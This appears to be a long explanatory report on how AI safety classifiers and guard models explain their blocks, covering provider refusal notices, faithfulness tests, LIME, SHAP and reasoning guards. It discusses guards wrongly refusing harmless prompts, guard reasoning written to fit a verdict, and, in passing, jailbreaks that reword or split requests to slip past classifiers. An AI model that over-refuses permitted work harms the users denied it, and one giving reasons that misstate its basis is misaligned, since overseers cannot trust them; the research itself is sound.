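Anthropic is fairly open about the decision itself. Its *Handle streaming refusals* separates classifier blocks from failed input checks and from refusals that the guarded model writes itself, and each arrives in a different form. If a weaker model answers instead, the response names that model. Later turns of the conversation may go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those responses also name it but contain no refusal notice, because no model refused in that turn. All of this information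 goes to the application's developer, so if the student uses a revision app built on Claude, she sees only what the developer passes on.

Most documented developer interfaces also return a policy area. Anthropic's interface has five values, which cover cybersecurity, biology, help with building competing AI models, reasoning extraction and all other harms. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error code, "cyber_policy", and Google's codes include "safety", "jailbreak" and "blocklist". Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, returns an error that includes the category behind the block.

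The sentence that accompanies a category usually adds little to it. Anthropic's example reads, "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." In an example from Amazon Web Services, the explanation for a blocked Fable 5 request is that it triggered restrictions on cyber content. Google's sample message includes the phrase "safety violations (harmful content)" and a request that the developer modify the input.

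Google offers more detail for some blocks. *Safety and content filters*, which covers Gemini on Google's cloud service, gives an example of a blocked response with a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.43 for dangerous content, along with scores for three other categories. A developer can see that the response far exceeded the threshold for one category and was far below it for the rest. But these scores come from adjustable filters, which are off by default on recent models and return no scores when off. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes separate built-in protections that customers cannot change, which cover severe harms including cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

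Some blocks come without even a policy area. Anthropic leaves both the category and the explanation empty when a refusal does not match a named category, and its guide describes this as normal and permanent. Google Cloud can reject a prompt with the code "OTHER" or a code for an unspecified reason. Users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 may see only "This content can't be shown". That discloses less than an older notice, still used in some models and app versions according to OpenAI, which mentions possible cybersecurity or biological risk. Anthropic now discloses more than it once did. *串流拒絕*, an earlier Chinese edition of its guide to streaming refusals, shows a response with a bare refusal marker and warns developers that no further message will come.

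There is less public evidence about Meta. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that the model's "multi-layered mitigations" are adequate. That conclusion covers the safeguards as a whole and cannot explain a particular block. Meta's Llama Guard returns a category, but developers can't learn from running it what messages users of Meta's own assistant receive.

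At OpenAI, a high volume of recent biology or cybersecurity requests that its systems classify as risky can trigger additional checks on every request to some GPT-5.6 models, whatever the topic. If the student spent an evening revising toxicology and then asked for help with French grammar, these checks could delay the answer, and no analysis of the grammar question would reveal why. OpenAI states that a notice does not by itself mean it has found a policy violation.

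Providers offer general advice instead of reasons. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters*, which covers the same model as the worked case, suggests simplifying long instructions because complicated conditional logic may look like an attempt to hide something. Anthropic is unusually direct here in admitting that harmless complexity can count against a prompt, but a developer still cannot tell whether it did in a given case. The document also suggests avoiding biology where an application doesn't need it. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered a refusal, or else clear the conversation, but the refusal details it documents do not identify that turn. OpenAI recommends narrowing the request and, for repeated mistakes, sending the request's identifier to its support staff.

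Anthropic's billing rules also give developers some indication of how often a category of block is wrong. The company charges for a refusal that arrives before any output if the category is biology, competing AI models or reasoning extraction, because it measures few false positives there. It does not charge for such refusals in cybersecurity, which suggests that it is less confident about those blocks. If the student's captopril question were one of the few mistakes in biology, the developer of her revision app would pay for the refusal.

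## What an explanation of a verdict must do

The pharmacy student can learn from a category such as "bio" which classifier fired, but not what in her question raised the score. An explanation should supply that reason. It should be faithful, meaning that it identifies what produced the verdict, and specific to the prompt. It should also stay the same when someone rewords the prompt without changing the verdict, help someone correct a mistake, and require few enough resources to be practical.

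These requirements are easier to examine with a simpler prompt than the student's. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about stopping a running program written in Python. Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 scores it 0.90 and blocks it, and an explanation attributes the block to the word "kill".

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers should evaluate plausibility and faithfulness separately, because an explanation can have either one without the other. "Kill" is a plausible reason for the block because most readers would guess it. But it would be the wrong reason if the classifier had responded to "How do I" instead, which could happen if most of the harmful prompts in its training data opened that way.

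People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They therefore reject human ratings as a test of faithfulness. They also reject comparisons with answers that people have marked as correct, because those answers reflect what the model should have done. An expert who looked for harmful words in the Python question would mark none, so an explanation that cited "kill" would fail the comparison even if "kill" had caused the block.

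An explanation must also do more than help people make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Such an explanation is most dangerous when someone believes it is true and acts on it, as a judge might after reading why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

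People give unfaithful explanations too. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that people may make a decision by one process and explain it by another. His examples are hiring and university admissions, where reasons such as "leadership" often disguise racial or gender discrimination. He warns that developers could optimise an algorithm to give "misleading but plausible explanations", even unintentionally. A safety team might do this if it chose the explanation method that led to the fewest complaints from blocked users.

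### Explanations and justifications

A justification gives reasons to think a verdict is right, whereas an explanation gives its cause. Suppose a classifier blocks a request for ransomware because of its informal tone. "The policy forbids ransomware" fully justifies the block but misstates its cause. In the case of the Python question, the word "kill" may explain the block, but nothing justifies it. The literature does not always distinguish the two. According to *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), Biran and Cotton group after-the-fact explanations under "prediction interpretation and justification".

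A reviewer who handles the student's appeal mainly needs to know whether the block was justified, and can decide that from the policy and her question, whatever made the classifier fire. The developer needs to know what caused the verdict, because a classifier that is right for a bad reason may be wrong on the next prompt. If tone triggered the ransomware block, the same request in formal English might get through.

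### Measuring faithfulness by deleting words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, turn the test of deleting words and scoring the text again into two measures. If *s*(*x*) is the score for the full text *x*, and *r* is the set of words that the explanation cites, then:

- comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *r*)
- sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*r* alone)

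Comprehensiveness should be high, because the score should fall a long way without the words that produced it. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the cited words alone should keep the score close to the original. These scores for the Python question are invented:

| Text given to the classifier | Score | Fall from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole question | 0.90 | – |
| The question without "kill" | 0.15 | 0.75 (comprehensiveness) |
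| "kill" alone | 0.85 | 0.05 (sufficiency) |
| The question without a random word | 0.88 | 0.02 (control) |

The last row controls for the fact that deleting any word makes a sentence slightly odd, which could itself lower the score. That oddness accounts for almost none of the fall here. The explanation is faithful because "kill" did raise the score, but the verdict is still wrong. A faithful explanation of a wrong verdict is valuable to a developer because it exposes the mistake.

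Sufficiency and comprehensiveness detect different faults in an explanation. If a prompt contained both "kill" and "murder", and either word alone was enough to keep the score high, an explanation that cited only "kill" would do well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because removing "kill" would change little. If "venom" raised the score only in combination with "concentrate", an explanation that cited only "venom" would do well on comprehensiveness, because removing the word would lower the score, but badly on sufficiency, because "venom" alone would not reproduce the score.

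Many methods give every word a number instead of selecting a few. DeYoung and colleagues test these methods by deleting the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaging the falls in the model's confidence. They then repeat this with the words ranked at random. On a task where a model judges how two sentences relate logically, the method LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.437, compared with 0.081 for the random ranking.

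In the same benchmark, one model's scores were clearly plausible but not faithful. The model had to extract the results of medical trials from long articles. Its attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each word, scored 0.506 for agreement with the passages that people had marked as evidence, where 1 is perfect and random scores reached 0.014. But deleting the words with the highest weights affected the model's confidence no more than deleting random words, with a comprehensiveness of −0.002 against −0.001. The model was not very accurate at this task, so there may have been little for an explanation to find, although a gradient-based method still reached a comprehensiveness of 0.046.

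Deleting words to test an explanation can also mislead. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts masking as a valid test only if the model saw masked text in training. A classifier that has never seen anything like "How do I a Python process" could give it an almost arbitrary score. Different explanations can also pass the same test. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), a study of a model that plans vehicle routes, three attribution methods did about equally well at finding an item that changed the model's decision when altered, but they highlighted different kinds of information.

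Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always diverge on some inputs, and a single counterexample is weak evidence about whether a method is good enough to use. They suggest measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) reviews evidence that the faithfulness of importance scores varies across models, tasks and inputs, along with theoretical work suggesting that consistently faithful scores may be impossible. A developer who has checked a method on chemistry questions in English would have to check it again on computer code.

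### Specific to one prompt and stable under rewording

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, require an explanation to have "local fidelity", meaning that it matches the model's behaviour on the input in question and on similar inputs. A general list of words that usually raise a classifier's scores does not meet this requirement, because "kill" might be at the top of the list when a different word caused a particular block.

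The explanation should also stay the same when the wording changes harmlessly. If "How can I kill a Python process?" also scores 0.90, the reason should still be "kill". Jacovi and Goldberg state the underlying assumption that similar texts with similar verdicts should get similar explanations. If the verdict changes, the explanation may have to change too. "How do I stop a Python process?" might score 0.10, and then there would be no block to explain.

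Stability is easier to fake than faithfulness. A program that always highlighted the longest word would cite "process" for both versions of the question and be wrong both times. Stability is also awkward to test on text. With images, a tester can make a change too small to see, and Lipton notes that moving a single pixel can produce a very different map of the important regions. Text does not allow such small changes, so a tester has to reword the prompt and judge whether the meaning is the same. Jailbreaks make this harder because an attacker may reword a request specifically to change the score while keeping the meaning.

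### Usable for a correction

Lipton discusses proposed European rules that would let people contest an algorithm's decisions. He argues that an explanation would help them only if it contained claims that someone could show to be false and came with a way to change the decision once they had. A programmer could dispute almost nothing in Anthropic's example notice, which attributes a refusal to possible "cyber harm". If told that the word "kill" raised the score, the programmer could test that claim by deleting the word. They could also reply that killing a process just means stopping it, but the reply would achieve nothing unless someone at the service could overturn the block.

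The developer also has to correct the classifier, and Ribeiro and colleagues have some experimental evidence on this. They trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly, but the explanations of its verdicts included words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and were unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on websites about the two subjects, where such headers were no help.

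The researchers then showed explanations to online workers who were not machine learning experts and asked which words the classifier should ignore. After each round, they removed those words and retrained it. Three rounds took each line of workers about 11 minutes in total and produced classifiers that did better on the websites, which none of the workers had seen. This classifier was easy to repair because it worked from single words, which the researchers could delete. The developer of a guard model can't delete "kill" in the same way, and would have to add examples of harmless programming questions that contain the word, retrain the model and check what else had changed.

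### LIME and SHAP

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, can explain a classifier without access to its internals. It makes many copies of a prompt with random words missing, gets a score for each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results:

score ≈ *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if the copy contains word *i* and 0 otherwise. Copies closer to the original prompt count for more. The weight *w*ᵢ, the attribution for word *i*, estimates how much that word contributed. Copies of the Python question that still contained "kill" would mostly score high and the rest low, so "kill" would get by far the largest weight.

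Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, so they knew which features mattered. LIME found over 90% of them. A guard model is much more complicated, and the researchers acknowledge that LIME's kind of formula may fit some models badly even close to the original input. They suggest showing users an estimate of how well it fits. LIME also picks its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same prompt can produce different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

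*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP starts from a baseline score with no words known, adds the words one by one, and records how much each one changes the score. That change can depend on which words are already present, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. The average for each word is its attribution, and the attributions add up exactly to the difference between the prompt's score and the baseline. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that add up contributions, only SHAP combines this property with two others. Absent words get no credit, and a word's attribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.

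An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the words: 128 subsets for the seven-word Python question and more than a million for a 20-word prompt. Programs therefore estimate the values from a sample of subsets. Common approximations also assume that features occur independently, which is untrue of words in a sentence.

Even exact SHAP values can hide how words combine. Suppose two classifiers give these scores to a prompt that contains "concentrate" and "venom":

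| Words present | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "concentrate" only | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| "venom" only | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

SHAP gives each word an attribution of 0.40 for both classifiers. Classifier A responds only to the combination, which might well be a sign that someone wants to purify a toxin. Classifier B responds to each word separately, so with a threshold of 0.45 it would block the student just for mentioning venom. The developer would need to know which classifier it had before deciding what to fix. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to the assumption behind all such word scores that parts of the text contribute independently, which they do not endorse. The assumption is particularly poor for jailbreaks that spread a harmful request over several innocent phrases.

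SHAP's attributions have also had mixed results when researchers compared them with the effects of intervening in a model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied the method to features inside a model instead of words. In one set of tests, the attributions had a correlation of 0.256 with how much changing a feature affected the output, but no reliable relationship with the direction of the effect. A developer could use them as a rough guide to which features mattered, but not to whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

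### What an explanation costs

The amount of computation needed to explain only the blocked prompts depends on the method. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) ran LIME on a safety classifier with 1,500 altered copies of each prompt. In the earlier example of 500 flags in 1,000,000 exchanges, this would require 750,000 extra classifier runs, three-quarters as many as it takes to score all the traffic once. Testing a word that someone already suspects takes only 12 extra runs per flag, or 6,000 in total, with one run each for comprehensiveness and sufficiency and ten for random controls.

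*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes written reasoning as slow, as Wang and colleagues do, but a short explanation may need little computation and add little delay. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) reports that a guard trained to make its label and explanation consistent used less than 5% of the main model's computation and added 2–10% to the total delay.

### LEG, a classifier that highlights words

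Islam and Surdeanu built their own system, LEG ("lightweight explainable guardrail"), to give a verdict and highlight the words behind it in a single run. The middle-sized of its three versions, with 86 million parameters, took 8.28 milliseconds per prompt on a high-end graphics processor, which easily meets the requirement on computing time.

In LEG, a shared language model represents each word as a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. One small classifier combines these lists to label the whole prompt safe or unsafe, and another uses them to label each word. The words labelled unsafe are LEG's explanation. Both classifiers train together on the same representations, which may make them more likely to rely on the same evidence. However, the prompt classifier does not use the word labels, so the design does not guarantee that the words labelled unsafe are the ones that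 produced the verdict.

Other designs build in such a link. DeYoung and colleagues tested systems in which one model selects passages and a second model sees only those passages, so nothing else can affect its decision. On film reviews, these systems scored between 0.750 and 0.920, against 0.970 for a model that read the whole review. On a fact-checking task, the best of them did as well as a model that read the full text (0.877 against 0.870). The restriction guarantees only which words the second model saw. A developer would still not know why the first model chose them or how the second used them. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against trusting any claim that a model is interpretable by design until someone has tested it.

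To train the word classifier, Islam and Surdeanu needed prompts with labelled words, which the available safety datasets did not include. To get the labels, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, why each prompt was considered safe and, separately, why it was considered unsafe, each time requesting a list of the words responsible. They kept a prompt's word labels only if the model gave the correct verdict both times, even though one question presupposed the wrong one, and then kept only the words on both lists.

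For a request to hack into an account and steal personal data, both lists covered "hack" and "steal personal data". Only one included "account", so that word did not count as unsafe. The procedure produced word labels for 65.7% of the prompts in the dataset AEGIS2.0, 66.7% in WildGuardMix and 85.8% in ToxicChat0124. For the remaining prompts, LEG trained only on the overall label. The word labels record which words make a prompt unsafe according to GPT-4o-mini, so they are closer to a justification than to an explanation of anything LEG does.

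### Agreement with another model's labels

Islam and Surdeanu compared the highlighted words with these labels using F1, a combination of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The figures below, out of 100, are for the largest version of each system, trained and tested on separate parts of the same dataset:

| Source of the highlighted words | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat0124 |
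|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 31.74 | 33.40 | 17.69 |
| SHAP | 45.94 | 39.88 | 21.47 |
| Word classifier alone | 69.53 | 70.36 | 45.49 |
| LEG | 79.60 | 75.83 | 65.99 |

LEG's lead over SHAP is large, but the comparison gave LEG an advantage. LEG was trained on thousands of labels like those in the test, while LIME and SHAP used such labels only to set a cut-off between safe and unsafe words. LIME and SHAP also explained a different classifier that was trained only to judge whole prompts. If that classifier relied on words that GPT-4o-mini would not have chosen, even a perfectly faithful explanation of it would have scored badly.

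The word classifier in the third row is the best evidence that this measure has little to do with faithfulness. It labels individual words and does not classify the whole prompt, so it has no verdict to explain, yet it beat SHAP by more than 23 points on every dataset. The table measures plausibility, and only by the standard of another language model.

To check that standard against a person, the researchers had one expert mark the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each test set. The expert's labels agreed moderately with GPT-4o-mini's, at about 0.54, 0.55 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were about where a phrase ended, such as "kill" versus "kill someone". On AEGIS2.0, LEG's F1 was 66.11 against the expert's labels, compared with 79.60 against GPT-4o-mini's. LEG still matched the expert better than GPT-4o-mini did, which scored 53.28 when asked directly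 for the unsafe words. LEG can therefore highlight words that a person finds reasonable, but a person's opinion cannot establish that those words caused the verdict.

### What LEG's masking test shows

For faithfulness, Islam and Surdeanu used a separate test. They masked the words that LEG had most confidently labelled unsafe and measured how well it then classified the prompts. The scores are again F1 for the largest version, with training and test prompts from the same dataset:

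| Words masked | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat0124 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.75 | 87.97 | 79.76 |
| Top 1 | 66.11 | 83.91 | 70.94 |
| Top 2 | 50.31 | 80.15 | 63.23 |
| Top 3 | 37.8 | 77.68 | 56.84 |

The researchers conclude that the explanations are faithful. The AEGIS2.0 results suggest that the highlighted words mattered, since masking three of them lowered F1 by 50 points. On WildGuardMix, which combines ordinary and adversarial prompts, the same masking lowered it by only about 10. The test does not show whether those verdicts depended on evidence spread over many words or the highlighted words were the wrong ones. Even on AEGIS2.0, an F1 of 66.11 after masking the top word is possible only if LEG still flagged at least 49% of the unsafe prompts, so the top word was not essential to the verdict for about half of them.

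Masking a harmful word can make a prompt harmless. "How do I kill my neighbour?" is unsafe, but with "kill" masked it could be a question about inviting the neighbour to dinner. Islam and Surdeanu scored the masked prompts against their original labels, so a classifier that correctly judged the new text harmless would lose points. Masking the words on almost any sensible list of harmful words would therefore lower the score of almost any accurate classifier, even if the list was written by someone who had never seen LEG. To show that LEG's highlights contain information about LEG in particular, the researchers would need to compare them with such a list.

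The researchers would also need a control that masks random words, which neither the main experiment nor the appendices include. Without one, it is unclear how much of the fall came from masking itself. They do not describe training LEG on masked prompts, so the gaps alone may have caused errors, and three missing words could be a large part of a short prompt. Random masking probably would not cause a fall close to 50 points on AEGIS2.0, but it might account for much of the smaller fall on WildGuardMix.

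Other studies do include this control. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) compares each mask with a random one of the same size. *TAME* (2026) does the same for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples misbehaves more widely. Masking the 40% of tokens with the highest attributions cut the rate of misbehaviour 23-fold in one model family and 36-fold in another, while a random mask of equal size did not reduce it. Less predictable tokens also tended to have higher attributions. Words such as "steal" are rarer than "into", so the fairest control for LEG would mask harmless words about as rare as the highlighted ones.

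Islam and Surdeanu did not run the opposite test, in which LEG would see only the highlighted words, so it is unknown whether those words alone are enough for it to reach the same verdict. They also did not apply the masking test to LIME and SHAP. LEG's highlights may be more faithful than those of LIME and SHAP, but the published comparison covers only agreement with labels.

Using F1 also causes a problem with false positives. If LEG blocked the Python question, highlighted "kill" and then passed the question once "kill" was masked, its explanation would be faithful. But masking would have corrected the verdict, so F1 would rise, which in this test counts against the explanation. Measuring the change in the classifier's own score, as DeYoung and colleagues do, avoids this problem because it does not depend on which verdict was right.

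Islam and Surdeanu could have tested whether the words LEG highlighted had caused its false positives. They ran LEG on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. The largest version wrongly flagged 22.0% of the harmless prompts after training on AEGIS2.0 and 1.6% after training on WildGuardMix. They did not evaluate LEG's explanations on XSTest because it has no word labels, but the deletion measures do not need them.

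## Guard models that write out their reasons

LEG can highlight "kill" in the question about a Python process, but the highlight doesn't show which rule the question supposedly broke. A written explanation could, so some guard models, which are safety classifiers built from language models, write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. This reasoning is easy to read, but it may have little to do with why the model blocked a prompt.

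### Training a guard model to reason

GuardReasoner, the guard model that let through the fewest attacks in the *SoK* tests, learned from reasoning that another model had written. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, took about 127,000 examples from four public safety datasets, which had labels but no reasons. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each prompt, the response and the correct labels, and instructed it to write the steps in between. It wrote about 460,000 steps, or between three and four per example. The researchers then trained three sizes of Meta's Llama model to reproduce the steps and the labels by minimising:

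loss = −log P(steps, labels | instruction, prompt, response)

The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to GPT-4o's text and to the correct labels after it. GPT-4o had the labels before writing, so its reasoning steps justify an answer it was given. A model trained on these steps learns what a good justification looks like, but may not use one to choose its labels.

In a second stage, the researchers ran the trained model several times on each example and kept the examples it got right only some of the time. They then trained it to prefer correct outputs to incorrect ones, giving more weight to examples it usually got wrong. They judged correctness only by the labels, so this training would favour an output that reached the right label by a bad argument.

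The largest version of GuardReasoner averaged an F1 of 81.09 across six sets of prompts, against 77.99 for WildGuard and 68.47 for Llama Guard 3. Liu and colleagues also claim that GuardReasoner is more explainable because it outputs its reasoning along with the verdict.

### Supplying the policy with the content

GuardReasoner learned what counts as harmful from labelled examples, so a developer with different rules would have to retrain it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two guard models that take both the developer's policy and the content to classify as input. A gaming forum might supply rules on posts about cheating, and a review site rules on fake reviews. The model writes its reasoning and then its conclusion under that policy. OpenAI points out that a traditional classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples.

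OpenAI first developed this approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. In systems such as the one for GPT-5, Safety Reasoner reviews only what a faster classifier has flagged. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the total computation in some of OpenAI's launches.

In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each test item came with several policies and counted as correct only if the model was right about all of them. The larger model classified 46.3% of items correctly and the smaller one 43.6%. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and the general-purpose model from which OpenAI made the larger guard scored 32.5%. These scores are lower than the models' accuracy on individual policies. With five policies, a model that was right 86%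 of the time on each, independently, would score about 47%. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

### What a reviewer can do with a written reason

Suppose rule 4 of a biology policy forbids instructions for isolating toxins, and rule 7 allows questions about the history of licensed drugs. A guard model blocks the pharmacy student's question about captopril and writes that it violates rule 4 because it is about how scientists isolated parts of a venom. A reviewer can look up rule 4, see that the student asked for history rather than instructions, and lift the block under rule 7. If the service showed the student this text, she could dispute the block herself.

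The written reasons can also expose a fault in the policy. If the guard model cites rule 4 when it flags ten history questions, the developer may notice that the rule doesn't mention history, add an exception, and retest the questions.

The reviewer can use the text in this way even if it had no influence on the verdict, because the reviewer judges the argument on its merits. The developer's repair is less certain to work. If the word "venom" caused the block and the model cited rule 4 only because it sounded suitable, adding an exception to rule 4 might change nothing. Because the policy is an input, the developer can check this by deleting rule 4 and running the question again. If the block remains, rule 4 was not necessary for it, although another rule may have prohibited the same content.

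OpenAI recommends the reasoning to developers for understanding verdicts, but doesn't report that kind of test or a study of reviewers. Its evidence is a comment from Vinay Rao of ROOST, which worked on the release, that the model was skilful at explaining its reasoning. OpenAI also warns that the reasoning can include hallucinated content that doesn't reflect the policy supplied. A reviewer therefore has to check that the cited rule exists before deciding whether it applies.

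OpenAI says it did not directly train the reasoning text of either model. This permits the hallucinations, but it also avoids the risk that a model rewarded for convincing text would learn to write more convincingly without changing how it reached its verdicts.

### When the reasoning and the verdict disagree

A guard model can write that a prompt asks for ransomware and then label it "safe". *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-enforcement, and calls the reverse, in which the reasoning finds a prompt harmless but the label is "unsafe", over-enforcement. In both cases, the written reason evidently doesn't fully explain the verdict.

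They measure the problem with a score from 1 to 10:

consistency = λ × policy grounding + (1 − λ) × decision entailment

Policy grounding is high if the reasoning applies the right rule correctly, and decision entailment is high if the label follows from the reasoning. A language model assigns both scores, and the number λ sets their relative weight. For entailment, the model's instructions reserve 10 for reasoning that fully supports the label and 1 to 3 for a severe contradiction.

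To raise the score, the researchers had the model DeepSeek-R1 write reasoning for labelled examples, with the policy and the correct label in front of it, and discarded the examples that scored badly. They trained guard models on the rest. They also tried to tie the reasoning and the label together inside the model. First they identified the attention heads, components that carry information between parts of a text, that most affected each one. They then added up the average activations of each group to get one vector for the reasoning, *v*ᵣ, and one for the decision, *v*ᵧ. Training included the penalty:

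|*v*ᵣ − *v*ᵣ\*|² + |*v*ᵧ − *v*ᵧ\*|² + η |(*v*ᵧ − *v*ᵣ) − (*v*ᵧ\* − *v*ᵣ\*)|²

The starred vectors come from highly consistent examples, and η sets the weight of the last term, which keeps the difference between the two vectors close to its value in those examples. These are the results for prompts, using a base model with 7 billion parameters:

| Version | Consistency | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.02 | 69.94 |
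| Without the filtered reasoning | 9.13 | 75.90 |
| Without the internal penalty | 9.11 | 81.10 |
| Full ConsisGuard | 9.39 | 81.58 |

Most of the gain in F1 came from the filtered reasoning. Adding the internal penalty to it raised F1 by about half a point and consistency by 0.28.

The averages don't show how often a guard model recognises harm and still answers "safe". Wang, Chu and colleagues chart both kinds of failure but give no rates in the text. An average of 8.02 could mean that nearly every answer had a minor gap, or that a quarter of the answers contradicted themselves and scored 2 while the rest scored 10. The base model's score also varies within the paper and is 8.39 in another comparison.

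In that comparison, an ordinary preference-training method scored higher than ConsisGuard on consistency (9.65 against 9.36) but lower on F1 (80.69 against 81.58). Wang, Chu and colleagues suggest that such methods can improve consistency only superficially. The same doubt applies to any high score from a judge that reads only the text and the label, because a model that chose a label first and then wrote a paragraph to fit it could score 10 every time.

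Low consistency scores may be more useful than high ones. In the study, groups of examples with lower consistency also had lower F1, so a developer could send a human reviewer the verdicts that contradict the model's written reasoning.

### Whether the text causes the verdict

The concern that models write their reasons to fit an answer predates reasoning guards. In 2023, Turpin and co-authors showed that a language model's step-by-step reasoning can look plausible without reflecting the actual basis for its answer.

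Na tested this on a guard model trained with GuardReasoner's method. When the model generated its reasoning again for the same prompt, the majority verdict over several samples changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a linear probe to detect harmfulness at the point where the model gives its verdict. Near the start of the reasoning, the probe's confidence in the harmful class was about 0.67, the same as at the end. Na concludes that the verdict was effectively settled before the model wrote its reasoning.

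That conclusion is plausible, because the training text came from a model that already had the labels, but the evidence for it is indirect. Several samples of reasoning about one prompt will usually make much the same argument, so the verdict would stay the same even if it depended entirely on the reasoning. The probe may also be detecting the prompt's harmful topic, which is there from the start, rather than a decision about it. A more direct test would replace the reasoning on a harmful prompt with a fluent argument that the prompt is harmless, and measure how often the verdict changed.

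Na also argues on theoretical grounds that the reasoning can't contain any information about the correct label that the prompt lacks, because the guard model generates the reasoning from the prompt. But Na acknowledges that the reasoning could still make the label easier to compute, much as writing out the steps helps with long division.

### Arguing for both verdicts

In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) criticise earlier reasoning guards because a teacher model that has to justify a known label will argue for only one side. Their guard model, ARBITER, writes the best case that a prompt is safe and the best case that it is unsafe, then compares them. For the Python question, it might write that "kill" means stopping a program, then that "kill" suggests violence, and conclude that the word "process" makes the harmless reading more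 likely. It then outputs a label and, if the label is "unsafe", quotes phrases from the prompt as evidence.

The base model, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, wrote the training text without the labels, using at most 24 tokens for each case and 40 for the comparison. The researchers then added the correct label to every example, so where the base model had chosen the wrong side, the label contradicted the text. An extra term in the training pushed the comparison towards the correct side, but ARBITER could still have learned to give labels that its reasoning did not support.

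Two annotators read 200 of ARBITER's outputs and found that the written comparison agreed with the final label in about 85% of them. In the other 15%, a reviewer would not find support for the label in the text. The written comparison matched the correct label about 80% of the time. On the full test set that the sample came from, ARBITER's final labels were right for about 86% of safe prompts and about 86% of unsafe ones. The sample is too small for a precise estimate of this gap, but the gap suggests that the final labels depended on something the written comparison left out.

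The evidence phrases are easier to test than the reasoning. Islam and colleagues took prompts that ARBITER had correctly flagged, deleted the phrases it cited, and ran it again. When they deleted all the phrases, the average probability of "unsafe" changed as follows:

| Dataset for training and testing | Original | After deletion | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 0.99 | 0.192 | 0.808 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.99 | 0.561 | 0.439 |
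| ToxicChat0124 | 0.99 | 0.428 | 0.572 |

Measuring how ARBITER's confidence changes when its cited phrases are removed gives better evidence of faithfulness than LEG's masking test, which measures accuracy. On WildGuardMix, however, the average probability stayed above one half after every cited phrase was removed, so the verdicts depended on more than those phrases.

As with LEG, the test had no control that deleted either random words or harmful phrases chosen without reference to the model. It also left out false positives, where a reviewer would most want to know what went wrong, and did not cover the two cases or the comparison. ARBITER's phrases may well be faithful to some degree, but the paragraph above them could still be unfaithful.

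### Reasons reconstructed after the verdict

Writing both cases is slow. ARBITER took 9.8 seconds per prompt when running on one prompt at a time. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, the same researchers (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) built a faster model, LR-Guard, that decides without writing any reasoning. It replaces the text with 32 learned tokens that don't correspond to words. Eight stand for the safe case, eight for the unsafe case and 16 for the comparison. LR-Guard processes all 32 at once, and it is trained to bring its activations at those positions closer to the ones ARBITER computes for the matching text.

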